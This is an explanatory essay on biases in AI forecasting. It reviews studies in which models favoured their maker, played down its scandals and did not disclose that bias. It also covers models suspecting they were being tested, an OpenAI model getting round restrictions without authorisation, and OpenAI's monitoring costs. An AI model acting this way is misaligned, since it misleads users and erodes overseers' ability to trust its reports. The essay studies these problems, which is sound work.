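| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | About 0 | About 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | −1.2 | −3.9 |

Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance of the bubble popping 6.5 percentage points lower when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic. This difference is about as large as the bias towards teammates in Price's dart-throwing contest.

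The averages combine wordings that produced very different results. On the AGI question, Gemini's answers were 9.7 points less favourable to Google in the casual wording, but 0.4 points more favourable in the formal one. The GPT models' answers shifted slightly towards OpenAI in some wordings and away from it in others. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 favoured their maker in every wording of both questions, so the evidence of consistent bias is strongest for them.

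A model might also have had a legitimate reason to consider the company. The company's finances would be relevant if the model interpreted the bubble question as partly about whether the investment would succeed. Gemini sometimes reasoned this way, discussing Google's computing power and the threat to its search business. This interpretation can explain most of Gemini's shift on the bubble question, but not the shift in the Claude models. The AGI question leaves less room for this interpretation because it covers any company.

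Betley and colleagues attribute the Claude results at least partly to the models' "values", meaning general preferences such as wanting to support Anthropic. If they are right, the bias is closer to human desirability bias than to the halo effect. But they inferred these preferences from the models' answers, which could also reflect a high opinion of the company.

### How often the models disclosed the bias

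Betley and colleagues used another language model to classify what each model wrote about its conflict of interest, in both its reasoning and its final answer. On the bubble question, Claude models often wrote that Anthropic had made them, but seldom that this had affected their estimate. No model reported such an effect in more than 3.2% of its reasoning on either question. On the AGI question, the models rarely mentioned a conflict.

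The researchers could see only summaries of most models' reasoning, but they obtained Claude Opus 4.8's in full. On the bubble question, 39% of that reasoning presented the estimate as honest or unbiased despite the link to Anthropic. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment similarly denied that liking a lecturer had affected their other ratings. The researchers suggest that a model may be trying to be fair without being able to detect that it is failing. A disclaimer such as "I'm made by Anthropic" therefore doesn't show that the model has corrected its estimate.

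Bias can also affect which evidence a model provides. In another test, a user was choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid one at a different company, and asked only for relevant research papers. According to one paper, employees can make a dull job more interesting by reshaping it. Claude Fable 5 cited that paper in 50% of answers when the new job was at Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Someone who asks a model only for evidence about AI companies, and then makes their own forecast, could be misled in the same way.

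Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models. They developed most of the tests by trying them on Claude models first, so they were more likely to keep tests on which Claude did badly. The tests also don't distinguish a model that keeps its preferences out of its forecasts from one that has no preferences, so GPT-5.5 could be either with respect to OpenAI.

### Grading answers by their labels

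The same researchers tested whether a model's reputation affects judgements of its work. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write four answers to each question, then randomly labelled the answers as the work of four other models. Two of these, Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o, were more capable than the other two, Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini. AI agents then picked the best answer to each question. Because the labels were random, an unbiased agent would have picked each label about 25% of the time.

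The agents preferred answers labelled with the names of more capable models. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases, the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%, and one of the two labelled as weaker models in the other 37%. OpenAI's agent, Codex, and an agent based on Alibaba's Qwen also favoured the stronger models' labels.

This is close to a halo effect, because a good impression of the supposed author raised the agent's judgement of an answer it could read. Landy and Sigall's students similarly gave an essay a higher mark because of the author's photograph. Unlike the photograph, the label would normally be useful evidence, since a capable model usually does write better answers. In this experiment the true correlation between label and quality was zero, which makes the whole effect halo error, but the agents could not have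 known about the zero correlation.

Belief in a model's ability doesn't fully explain the agents' choices. On everyday questions, Claude Code chose Claude Opus 3 more often than GPT-4o, while Codex did the reverse. But when the researchers asked the agents' underlying models to rate how good the four labelled models were at such questions, Claude rated GPT-4o above Claude Opus 3, and GPT-5.4 rated Claude Opus 3 slightly above GPT-4o. The agents may therefore have favoured their own companies as well as the stronger models. The evidence is weaker for Codex, which showed no preference between the two stronger models on proofs.

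The bias disappeared in both Claude Code and Codex when the researchers hid the labels by telling the agents to load only the questions and answers. A vaguer instruction to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment worked for Claude Code but not for Codex. Without such instructions, readers would have had little warning of the bias, because none of the 1,500 transcripts the researchers checked included any mention that the labels might have affected the choices.

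Two other experiments suggest that labels can have a large effect. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged their own and one another's writing. Claude preferred its own text 47% of the time when there were no labels and 60% when the labels were correct. When the researchers labelled Claude's text as Gemini's, the figure fell to 18%.

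*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a test in which ten models judged sets of requirements for a story. All the sets were chosen from the same list, so the models couldn't recognise their own by writing style. They didn't favour their own choices when the source was hidden. But they gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own and lower scores to choices labelled as another's, even when the labels were false.

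These results matter for measuring who is ahead because researchers increasingly use language models to grade other models' work. If the grader is given the developers' names, it may score a well-regarded developer's new model higher than the model deserves. A forecaster who then combined those scores with the developer's reputation would count the reputation twice.

### Missing information as a rival explanation

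A model may also give one country's companies more favourable forecasts because it knows less about them. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1 and China's DeepSeek R1 to forecast the end-of-2024 share prices of 4,978 Chinese companies. Both models' training data ended around the middle of that year, so neither could have learned the results.

ChatGPT's share-price forecasts were 2.4 yuan higher on average, or 12.5% of the average actual price. ChatGPT also predicted higher earnings and described the companies more positively. This optimism made its forecasts less accurate, with an average error 12.3% larger than DeepSeek's for share prices and 67.8% larger for earnings.

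One would expect the opposite if each model favoured its own country. Cao and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT had seen too little of the Chinese news, much of which was unfavourable. Between mid-2022 and mid-2024, the average company in the study appeared in about 27 articles in the Chinese media they checked but fewer than two in the American media. Three of their tests help to distinguish the effect of missing news from that of favouritism.

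| Test | Prediction if ChatGPT favours Chinese companies | Prediction if ChatGPT lacks Chinese news | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give both models summaries of Chinese news | ChatGPT stays more optimistic | The gap closes | The gap closed |
| Ask about 100 invented companies with Chinese names | ChatGPT is more optimistic | No gap | No significant gap |
| Look at companies whose good news appeared almost entirely in China | ChatGPT is more optimistic | ChatGPT is more pessimistic | ChatGPT's forecasts were about 0.7 yuan lower |

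In the first and most direct test, ChatGPT lowered its price forecasts by about 3.2 yuan when given the news, while DeepSeek's average hardly changed. The remaining difference between the models was not statistically significant. The models also gave similar forecasts for 5,844 American companies, which were probably well covered in both models' training data.

Zhang (2026), discussing the study in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, found the news experiment convincing but raised doubts about the rest. The models made all their forecasts from the standpoint of mid-2024, and the study compared only OpenAI's models with DeepSeek's, so the results may not apply to other periods or other developers' models. Zhang also questioned the test with invented companies, because if the models could produce forecasts for companies that didn't exist, their forecasts for real companies may not have depended much on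 information about those companies either.

Neither model forecast well. Zhang calculated from the published figures that DeepSeek's average price error was about 8.8 yuan, or roughly 42.5% of the average forecast price. ChatGPT's error was only about 1.1 yuan larger, so removing the difference between two models can still leave both with large errors.

The third row of the table is the most useful for AI forecasts. An American model that lacks news about a Chinese laboratory could overrate it if the missing news was bad, or underrate it if the news was good, so lowering every forecast about China would not correct the error. The effect may be smaller for well-known laboratories such as DeepSeek, which get a lot of attention in English. ChatGPT's excess optimism about prices was about 30% smaller for Chinese companies whose shares also traded in the United States.

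A forecaster can reduce the problem by giving the model recent documents about every actor, including documents in the actor's own language. Letting the models search the web closed 78% of the gap in price forecasts, which was less than supplying the news directly did. People who read only English may have the same gaps in their knowledge as the models.

### Preferences between countries

Missing information doesn't explain every national bias. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model how to answer users. Each model chose between countries in pairs of scenarios. After post-training, six of the seven had shifted towards their developer's country or region. The largest shift was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from neutral on China to strongly favourable.

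The two models in each pair were first trained on the same text, so gaps in that text can't easily explain why their preferences changed. But the choices were not forecasts. Cao and colleagues found no sign that Chinese names alone made ChatGPT more optimistic than DeepSeek about invented companies, so a preference that affects political choices may not affect financial predictions.

*Do language models favor their home countries?* reports that GPT and DeepSeek agreed more with flattering falsehoods about a world leader when they rated that leader more favourably. This resembles a halo effect on factual beliefs. But the models didn't always favour their own country's leader. DeepSeek rated China's leader, Xi Jinping, higher than the Western models did, but it rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than Xi.

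*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether an author's nationality affects how far models agree with a text. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics, including vaccines and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with every statement under ten conditions, such as attributing it to "a person from China", to another AI model or to no source, which produced 192,000 ratings.

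All four models agreed less with statements when told that a Chinese person had written them. The effect was strongest in DeepSeek, itself a Chinese model, whose agreement fell by about 6% overall and 24% on international politics. Agreement by OpenAI's o3-mini fell by only 2.6% on international politics.

DeepSeek's reasoning suggests that its lower agreement came from expectations about what a Chinese person would believe, rather than simple dislike of Chinese people. It agreed 85% with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when the author was described as "a person", but 0% when the author was "a person from China". In the second case, it reasoned that a Chinese person would be expected to support the Chinese government's position that Taiwan is part of China. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed about 1% more with statements attributed to Chinese authors.

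The model seems to have judged whether the statement suited the author, which differs from a horn effect. Either error could distort a forecast that relied on a model to assess expert opinions on China's AI industry. The model might give less weight to a Chinese engineer's criticism of a Chinese laboratory than to the same criticism from an American. Removing authors' nationalities would avoid this, but it would also hide useful information about who was in a position to know.

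### Downplaying a maker's controversies

People often form an impression of a company by asking a chatbot about it, and the company may have made that chatbot. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked 25 kinds of question, such as how a story reflected on the company or whether the user should change their behaviour because of it. Other language models scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it.

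The researchers measured how much more favourably a company's models answered about stories about that company, after adjusting for how bad each story was and how favourable each model's answers were in general. On their scale, 0 means no partiality, and 1 means the most favourable possible answers about the model's own company and the least favourable about all the others.

| Company | Partiality | Clear evidence of partiality? |
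|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | No |
| Meta | −0.003 | No |
| Google | −0.011 | No |

Missing information is a less likely explanation here, because the researchers gave the models the stories they discussed. Adjusting for the models' training cutoffs also barely changed the results. Some models did doubt stories from after their cutoffs. In at least 23 answers, Claude models suggested that the user might be testing them, for example with invented documents that made Anthropic look bad.

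Finke and Casper couldn't tell why some companies' models were partial. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for example by training them on documents written by its own staff. They also consider whether a model might have developed that goal by itself. For each of the four companies with clear evidence of partiality, the newest model tested was the least partial. That could mean that the problem is shrinking, or that newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

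OpenAI's models were slightly partial here but showed no bias towards OpenAI on Betley and colleagues' forecasting questions. A model that passes one test of impartiality may therefore fail another. Similarly, a chatbot that plays down its maker's scandals won't necessarily overrate the company's technical progress, but it could still affect a user's forecast by improving their impression of the company.

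### From biased answers to wrong forecasts

None of these tests asked models which company or country would make the fastest AI progress and then checked the answers. The bubble question came closest, but it was about the industry as a whole. Its outcome is still unknown, so the 6.5-point shift shows that Claude Opus 4.7 was inconsistent but not which of its answers was more accurate.

The more favourable answer could be the more accurate one. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether 16 models judged good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and found that 14 leaned towards optimism while Anthropic's leading models leaned towards pessimism. If Claude generally overestimates the chance of bad events, a bias towards Anthropic might bring its estimate closer to the truth. A name-swap test cancels out this general tendency, so it detects favouritism well but cannot measure accuracy.

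*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) combined a swap test with questions that had known answers. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised models' salary predictions by about 10%. Models also overestimated the number of degrees and other qualifications awarded by AI programmes by about 28% more than they did for similar computing programmes. The second result shows a real error, but it concerns AI as a field rather than a particular company or country.

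Researchers could test forecasts of progress by asking models how many points each company will gain on a named index over six months. One version of the question would name the companies and give facts about their chips, staff and past scores, and another would give the same facts without the names. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a method that would test for the halo effect more directly. Researchers ask a model to rate one quality of something, then add a good or bad description of an unrelated quality and see whether the rating changes. For an AI company, the unrelated quality could be generosity to charity.

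The forecasts with names might be more accurate, because a name can lead a model to use relevant facts that the researchers left out. Researchers would therefore have to compare the forecasts with and without names to the actual results before concluding that the names reduced accuracy.

Researchers could take an older language model whose training data ended before last year, turn off web search, and ask it to forecast who would lead in AI that year. They could score its forecasts immediately. This wouldn't work with people, who can't forget who led. The researchers would still have few independent results to work with.

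## Arguments about which actors will lead in AI

People who argue in public about who will lead in AI cite a cause, such as freedom, care or talent, and leave readers to judge how strong it is. They seldom give a probability or name an index. A reader can apply a simple version of the name-swap test by deleting the actor's name and asking what the remaining facts would suggest about an unknown company or country.

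### Free societies innovate faster

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that new technology destroys old businesses, so rulers who depend on those businesses have a reason to block it. They thought that nobody can block it for long where many people share power, and that inventors there can expect to keep what they earn. Acemoglu and Robinson accepted that authoritarian countries can grow quickly for a while, but expected China's growth to fade unless its politics changed.

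*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run, but income depends on much more than invention. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (2017), by Gao, Zang and colleagues, studied invention directly, using data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010. It found that democracy had no direct positive effect on how many patents a country produced, how often later patents cited them or how original they were.

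An authoritarian government can speed up progress in some kinds of AI. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that unrest in parts of China led local governments to buy more facial-recognition technology. The companies that won these contracts then developed more new software, for commercial customers as well as the state. But rulers have an obvious use for facial recognition, and they have more reason to hold back language models, which can produce text they dislike.

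The American lead in late 2026 fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because the United States and China differ in many ways besides political freedom, including their access to chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek an advantage in AI partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the proposal at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). If democracies stay ahead because they have cut off their rival's chips, their lead does little to show whether free societies are more inventive.

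American developers are also subject to government control. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer.

Without the countries' names, the argument is that one country has the best chips and plenty of private investment, while the other has fewer advanced chips and is several months behind. Those facts favour the first country whatever its form of government, even if political freedom helped it attract the investment.

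### Careful developers can stay in front

The hope that a careful group could build advanced AI first is older than today's leading AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a 2008 essay that the first AI to pass a certain threshold of self-improvement could determine what happened afterwards. If so, one group with enough talent and money might secure a good outcome by building a safe design first. This hope was most plausible if the main obstacle was a missing insight, since a small team can have an insight before a large one.

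In a comment on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's 2025 essay *The problem of graceful deference*, Wei Dai, another early writer on the subject, said Yudkowsky was wrong to believe that a small team could win the AI race while also carrying the burden of safety work. He also said Yudkowsky hadn't worried enough about inspiring others to enter the race. Dai said these mistakes had seemed obvious to him at the time and that he had argued against them.

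The two handicaps multiply. If rivals have ten times as many researchers, and safety work takes up a third of the small team's time, each member of the team has to achieve 15 times as much per hour of ordinary research as a rival to keep pace (10 divided by two-thirds). A brilliant insight might make up for that, but it can't replace chips. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that some of its staff noticed in the mid-2010s that the computing power behind the largest models was growing tenfold each year, and came to think that it might matter more than anything else.

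Dai also asked why so few of Yudkowsky's readers had noticed the mistakes, and suggested that the cause might be a halo effect or his confident style. Dai thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to AI risk, and that readers had wrongly trusted his choice of strategy as well. Benson-Tilsen replied that being good at explaining the background is strong evidence of being good at strategy. He also thought that too many people could be deferring to Yudkowsky even if he was the best strategist. They disagreed about how strongly the two skills are correlated, which nobody has measured.

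Benson-Tilsen proposed that people say when they are relying on someone else's opinion. This would help anyone who collects forecasts, because ten people who repeat Yudkowsky's view provide only one independent opinion.

In a 2023 essay, Anthropic justified building advanced models as a way to do safety research. It argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in models with nearly human abilities, and that some safety methods work only on large models. On this view, a developer that is too cautious would fall far behind and have nothing relevant to study. The argument gives a careful developer a reason to want to be near the front, but it isn't evidence that the developer will succeed.

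The essay does suggest one way care could help. Anthropic says that techniques for making models helpful and honest are often "economically valuable". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, which makes it better behaved and easier to sell.

Anthropic's caution also reduced its early lead. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to customers only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic still reached the front later, but one company's success doesn't show that careful developers usually do well, and Anthropic also had investors who could pay for a great many chips.

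### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI's experience in 2026 better shows how much caution can set a developer back. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. In this kind of training, models practise tasks and earn rewards. OpenAI had just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and had early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI wrote that new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

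OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October. During that pause it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

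The two pauses lasted about 25 days in all. If OpenAI had been improving by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and made no progress during the pauses, it would have lost about 1 point. The true loss could be smaller, because some work continued, or larger, because some projects remained paused for longer.

Monitoring is a continuing cost. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the model activity being monitored. Suppose, as an extreme case, that this applied to all of the company's computing power, that its supply doubles every year, and that its models gain a fixed number of points with each doubling. Then:

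delay = log₂(1.2) × 1 year ≈ 0.26 years

The company would reach every score about three months late but would progress at the same rate. Its progress would also slow if monitoring took a growing share of computing power as models became more capable, or if each model helped build the next, because a late model would then delay later ones.

A pause puts a developer behind only if its rivals keep going. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other laboratories, though agreement could be difficult. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. If that is true, Anthropic's earlier care saved it time, but the claim is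 a competitor's account of its own advantage.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a more capable model isn't always more reliable. Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes a model more useful but may also lead it to get round restrictions. But OpenAI gained no customers from a model it couldn't release, so improving reliability may be the quickest way to benefit from a more capable model.

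OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and scored 5 points above the company's previous best. The pauses didn't take OpenAI out of the leading group, although nobody knows how much higher the model would have scored without them. With its name removed, OpenAI is a developer that lost about a month of some of its training, spends up to a fifth more on some of its computing and delays models that fail its tests. That description suggests slightly slower progress, with some protection against a much longer interruption after a serious accident.

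### Less constrained rivals will win

OpenAI has argued that constraints could decide the AI race. In proposals it sent to the White House in March 2025, it wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies had no right to train on copyrighted works, "the race for AI is effectively over". Such restrictions could plausibly affect the race, because more data usually makes a better model and legal disputes take time and money.

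OpenAI's pauses and the government's intervention over GPT-5.6 are evidence that constraints slow developers down. But the argument holds only if the rival is less constrained overall. Chinese developers can't freely buy the best American chips, and since 2023 the Chinese government has required public chatbots to follow its rules on political content. A country with loose rules on data can still face tighter constraints on progress than its rival.

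Constraints also change during a race. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It tightened its requirements the following year. A forecaster may therefore be wrong to assume that a careful developer will keep the same rules, or that a reckless one will overtake it.

Disliking a rival can make this argument more persuasive than it should be. Because of the compensation effect, a ruthless developer may seem more capable than its record justifies. Fear can also lead people to overestimate a rival, as it did when Americans expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of missiles that it never built.

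Calling a developer "unconstrained" leaves out how its constraints compare with its rival's. To check the argument without the names, a forecaster could list what each side lacks and estimate the delay in months. For example, losing access to some copyrighted books might delay one developer by a month, while a chip shortage might delay the other by eight.

### Open development outpaces closed development

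Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued for openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He compared AI to operating systems, where the freely available Linux had overtaken closed versions of Unix because many developers improved it. He expected the same to happen with Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and predicted that, starting in 2025, future Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry.

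That forecast was wrong. Google, whose leading models are closed, finished 2025 in first place on the leaderboard that Kalshi's traders were betting on. Zuckerberg's failure is only weak evidence against open development, because Meta could have fallen behind for other reasons. Chinese open-weight models did much better than Meta's, and in 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leader on average.

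The comparison with Linux is also imperfect. A volunteer can fix a few lines of Linux and send the fix back, and everyone's copy improves. Outsiders can adapt an open-weight model for their own purposes, but they can't easily combine thousands of such changes into a better model. Training the next model still takes many chips.

Even if openness speeds up research, it may not help the open developer get ahead. When DeepSeek published the method behind R1, its closed rivals could read it, but DeepSeek couldn't read theirs. Anthropic wrote in a 2023 essay that it generally doesn't publish work on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI.

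Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave a better reason for an open developer to expect an advantage. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that any protection from secrecy is temporary and that publishing helps attract talented people. Rivals who copy a published method don't also gain the researchers who joined because of it.

Connotations aside, an open developer gives away its models, receives free testing and some useful ideas in return, may find it easier to recruit, and gives up sales that could have paid for chips. Whether it gains on closed developers depends on the size of each effect. Open models have steadily lagged closed ones by several months, which suggests that openness has helped followers keep up more than overtake.

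### Talent density and the culture of DeepSeek

In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said that "talent density beats talent mass". He compared a team of 100 very capable people who share a mission with a team of 1,000 that contains 200 such people and 800 ordinary employees of big technology companies. The larger team has more talent, but Amodei preferred the smaller one because its members can trust one another and need fewer rules.

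Even if the 800 others contribute nothing useful, the larger team has twice as many excellent people, so the smaller team wins only if working in the larger one reduces each excellent person's output by more than half. If the 800 do some useful work, the loss has to be greater. Such losses are possible in a slow bureaucracy, but nobody has measured them in AI laboratories.

Anthropic's position in November 2026 supports Amodei's view, since it had far fewer staff than Google and a higher-scoring model. Meta's record is evidence against it. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that he was building an elite, "talent-dense" team, and Meta spent heavily on hiring researchers from its rivals, but sixteen months later Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top places. Good researchers also like to join companies that are already doing well, so talent density may partly result from success.

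DeepSeek makes it possible to compare what people said about a laboratory's culture before and after it became famous in January 2025.

| When | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, before DeepSeek released a model | Liang Wenfeng | For long-term work, ability, creativity and passion matter more than experience |
| 2024, after its V2 model | Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | DeepSeek had hired "inscrutable wizards" |
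| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng | The staff were not mysterious geniuses, but mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from top universities, who were free to choose their own projects |
| January 2025, after R1 | *Wired* and other outlets | Young researchers and a collaborative culture helped to explain DeepSeek's success |

Commentators did not reverse their view of DeepSeek as they did with Cisco and ABB. Liang, the founder, had described the same hiring policy well before R1, so reporters didn't invent it to fit the result. This makes the description better evidence than most praise of successful companies. But it came mainly from Liang, who was trying to recruit people, and outsiders such as Clark praised the staff only after DeepSeek had a successful model.

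In January 2025, the culture seemed to explain more than it had before. Many start-ups hire clever graduates and let them choose their projects, and reporters rarely write about the start-ups that fail. To learn whether the policy works, a researcher would have to find all the laboratories that had adopted it by 2023 and compare their later progress with that of similar laboratories that hadn't.

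DeepSeek also had advantages that were easier to count. Its parent, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before American export controls began. When the interviewer asked in July 2024 about raising money, Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He therefore thought that even an excellent team could not make up for a lack of chips.

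Later results don't suggest that the culture guaranteed fast progress. In October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14 points below Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Flash may not have been the strongest model DeepSeek could build. DeepSeek had a few hundred capable young researchers, a rich parent company and a limited supply of chips. A forecaster who knew only those facts in 2023, and not the laboratory's name, might have expected it to do well for its size, but would have had little reason to pick it over every other Chinese laboratory.

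### "Should lead" and "will lead"

Amodei's plan for democracies is mainly an argument about who should lead. In the same 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that he saw no strong reason to believe AI would naturally favour democracy. He wanted democracies to act because he thought they might otherwise lose. Readers who admire democracy could still take the essay as a prediction that democracies will win.

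Tegmark's criticism is also about what countries should do. He argues that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and that the first country to build it would lose control along with everyone else. He calls the race to build it a "suicide race". He also thinks that if the West adopts the entente plan, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety. His criticism would apply even if the United States were certain to finish first.

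Tegmark proposes that each country set binding safety standards for AI, as they already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control, but could not release AGI until they had shown with numbers that it was safe. He expects countries to adopt such standards out of self-interest, without needing a treaty first.

Several readers objected. One said that Tegmark's definition of tool AI was misleading, because it could include independent agents as long as someone could control them. Another doubted that countries limited to tool AI could stay competitive. A third, who writes as Noosphere89, argued that the dispute depends on whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Another commenter separated the two risks with a formula:

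P(permanent authoritarianism) = P(permanent authoritarianism if people keep control of AI) × P(people keep control of AI)

Two people might agree that the chance of permanent authoritarianism is 60% if humans keep control of AI. If one puts the chance of keeping control at 90%, the overall risk of authoritarianism is 54% and the risk of losing control is 10%. If the other puts it at 20%, those risks are 12% and 80%. They could then disagree about whether to race, even if they had the same opinion of China and democracy.

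Tegmark replied that racing would be unwise even for someone who feared authoritarianism far more than extinction, as long as nobody had a convincing plan for control. He also said that China's leaders seemed more worried about the risk than Western leaders did, a claim Noosphere89 considered weakly supported. Another reader asked what the United States should do if China clearly refused to cooperate, and warned that many people would have an incentive to claim it already had.

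None of these replies includes an estimate of who is likely to win. In a later post, Tegmark describes people who believe that superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that their own company or group had better be the one to build it. Someone who accepts that reasoning still has to show that their group can build it, rather than just hope so.

A belief about who should lead can properly affect a forecast if people act on it. Suppose democracies have a 50% chance of adopting Amodei's plan, an 80% chance of leading if they adopt it, and a 60% chance if they don't. Their overall chance of leading is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%. An advocate who forecasts 80% has assumed that democracies are certain to adopt the plan.

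### Whether a motive discredits a forecast

Critics of AI companies often point out that the companies profit from their own predictions. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that claims about the approach of AGI influence many debates about AI and make AI's present course appear inevitable. Tegmark suggests that the argument for racing may come from a desire to avoid regulation, and notes that tobacco and oil companies also found creative arguments against regulation.

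A motive is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Suppose public information suggests that a company has a 30% chance of leading. An independent expert would predict a win in 80% of cases where the company goes on to lead and 20% of cases where it doesn't, so a forecaster who hears the expert predict a win should raise the chance to about 63%. The company's chief executive would predict a win in 95% of cases where it leads and 90% of cases where it doesn't, so the same prediction from the chief executive should raise the chance only to about 31%.

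The chief executive's motive makes the statement almost worthless as evidence, but it is no reason to put the company's chance of winning below 30%. A critic who says "they would say that" and concludes that the company will lose is also mistaken. The speaker's reasons can be good whatever the motive, and a reader can check some of them, such as a figure for chips, without trusting the company's opinion of itself.

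Forecasters can also be wrong when they have no motive to favour the actors they expect to lead. In a memo that leaked in May 2023, the Google engineer Luke Sernau told colleagues that open-source developers were overtaking both Google and OpenAI. He had no obvious reason to flatter his employer's competitors. Three and a half years later, closed models from American companies were still ahead.

One useful check on a claim is whether people with no motive to make it agree. Tegmark applies this check to the claim that people could lose control of advanced AI. He tells readers who distrust Altman and Amodei on this point to consider the views of academics, and of employees who risked their shares in a company by speaking out. He also includes the companies' investors, who are less convincing because they gain if others overrate the technology.

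Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. When OpenAI wrote that its new safeguards had delayed research, it gave investors a reason to worry, which makes the statement more believable. But OpenAI also wanted regulators and the public to see it as responsible, so the statement also served its interests. In a 2023 essay, Anthropic admitted that its work on AI may bias its expectation of rapid progress. The admission is honest, but readers can't tell from it how far to adjust the forecast.

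Dai suggested that a halo effect had protected Yudkowsky's strategy from criticism. That may be correct, but the strategy's weakness was the resources it required. Evidence that readers admired Yudkowsky would not have shown that a small team must lose.

### Sincere optimism and deliberate exaggeration

People who make over-optimistic forecasts may believe them, or may know they are too high. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, uses the term "Machiavelli factor" for deliberately inflating forecasts to get projects started. He was responding to an article by Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman that attributed executives' errors mainly to honest optimism.

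Flyvbjerg's evidence came from transport projects. Urban railways cost far more than planners had forecast and carried, on average, only half the passengers forecast. The errors stayed about the same size over 70 years. Flyvbjerg argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, especially the outside professionals whom planners hired. He and his colleagues compared technical, economic, psychological and political explanations and found that the political one fitted best, which interviews with forecasters supported.

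The lack of improvement suggests dishonesty but doesn't prove it. Sincere people can fail to learn from results, as the over-optimistic football fans did. Errors can also persist because officials who approve the proposals with the best forecasts will tend to choose those whose planners made the largest honest mistakes. The interviews are important because they are more direct evidence of what forecasters intended.

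Sincere optimism and deliberate exaggeration need different remedies. An executive who is sincerely too optimistic wants to know the truth and will probably welcome a comparison with similar projects. One who has exaggerated on purpose has little reason to use such a comparison, so only a penalty for bad forecasts or a check by someone with nothing to gain is likely to help.

In AI, the direction of the exaggeration depends on the audience. A company has a reason to tell investors that it will win, but to tell the government that it will lose unless a rule it dislikes is relaxed. OpenAI's warning about copyright in March 2025 fits the second pattern, though OpenAI may have believed it.

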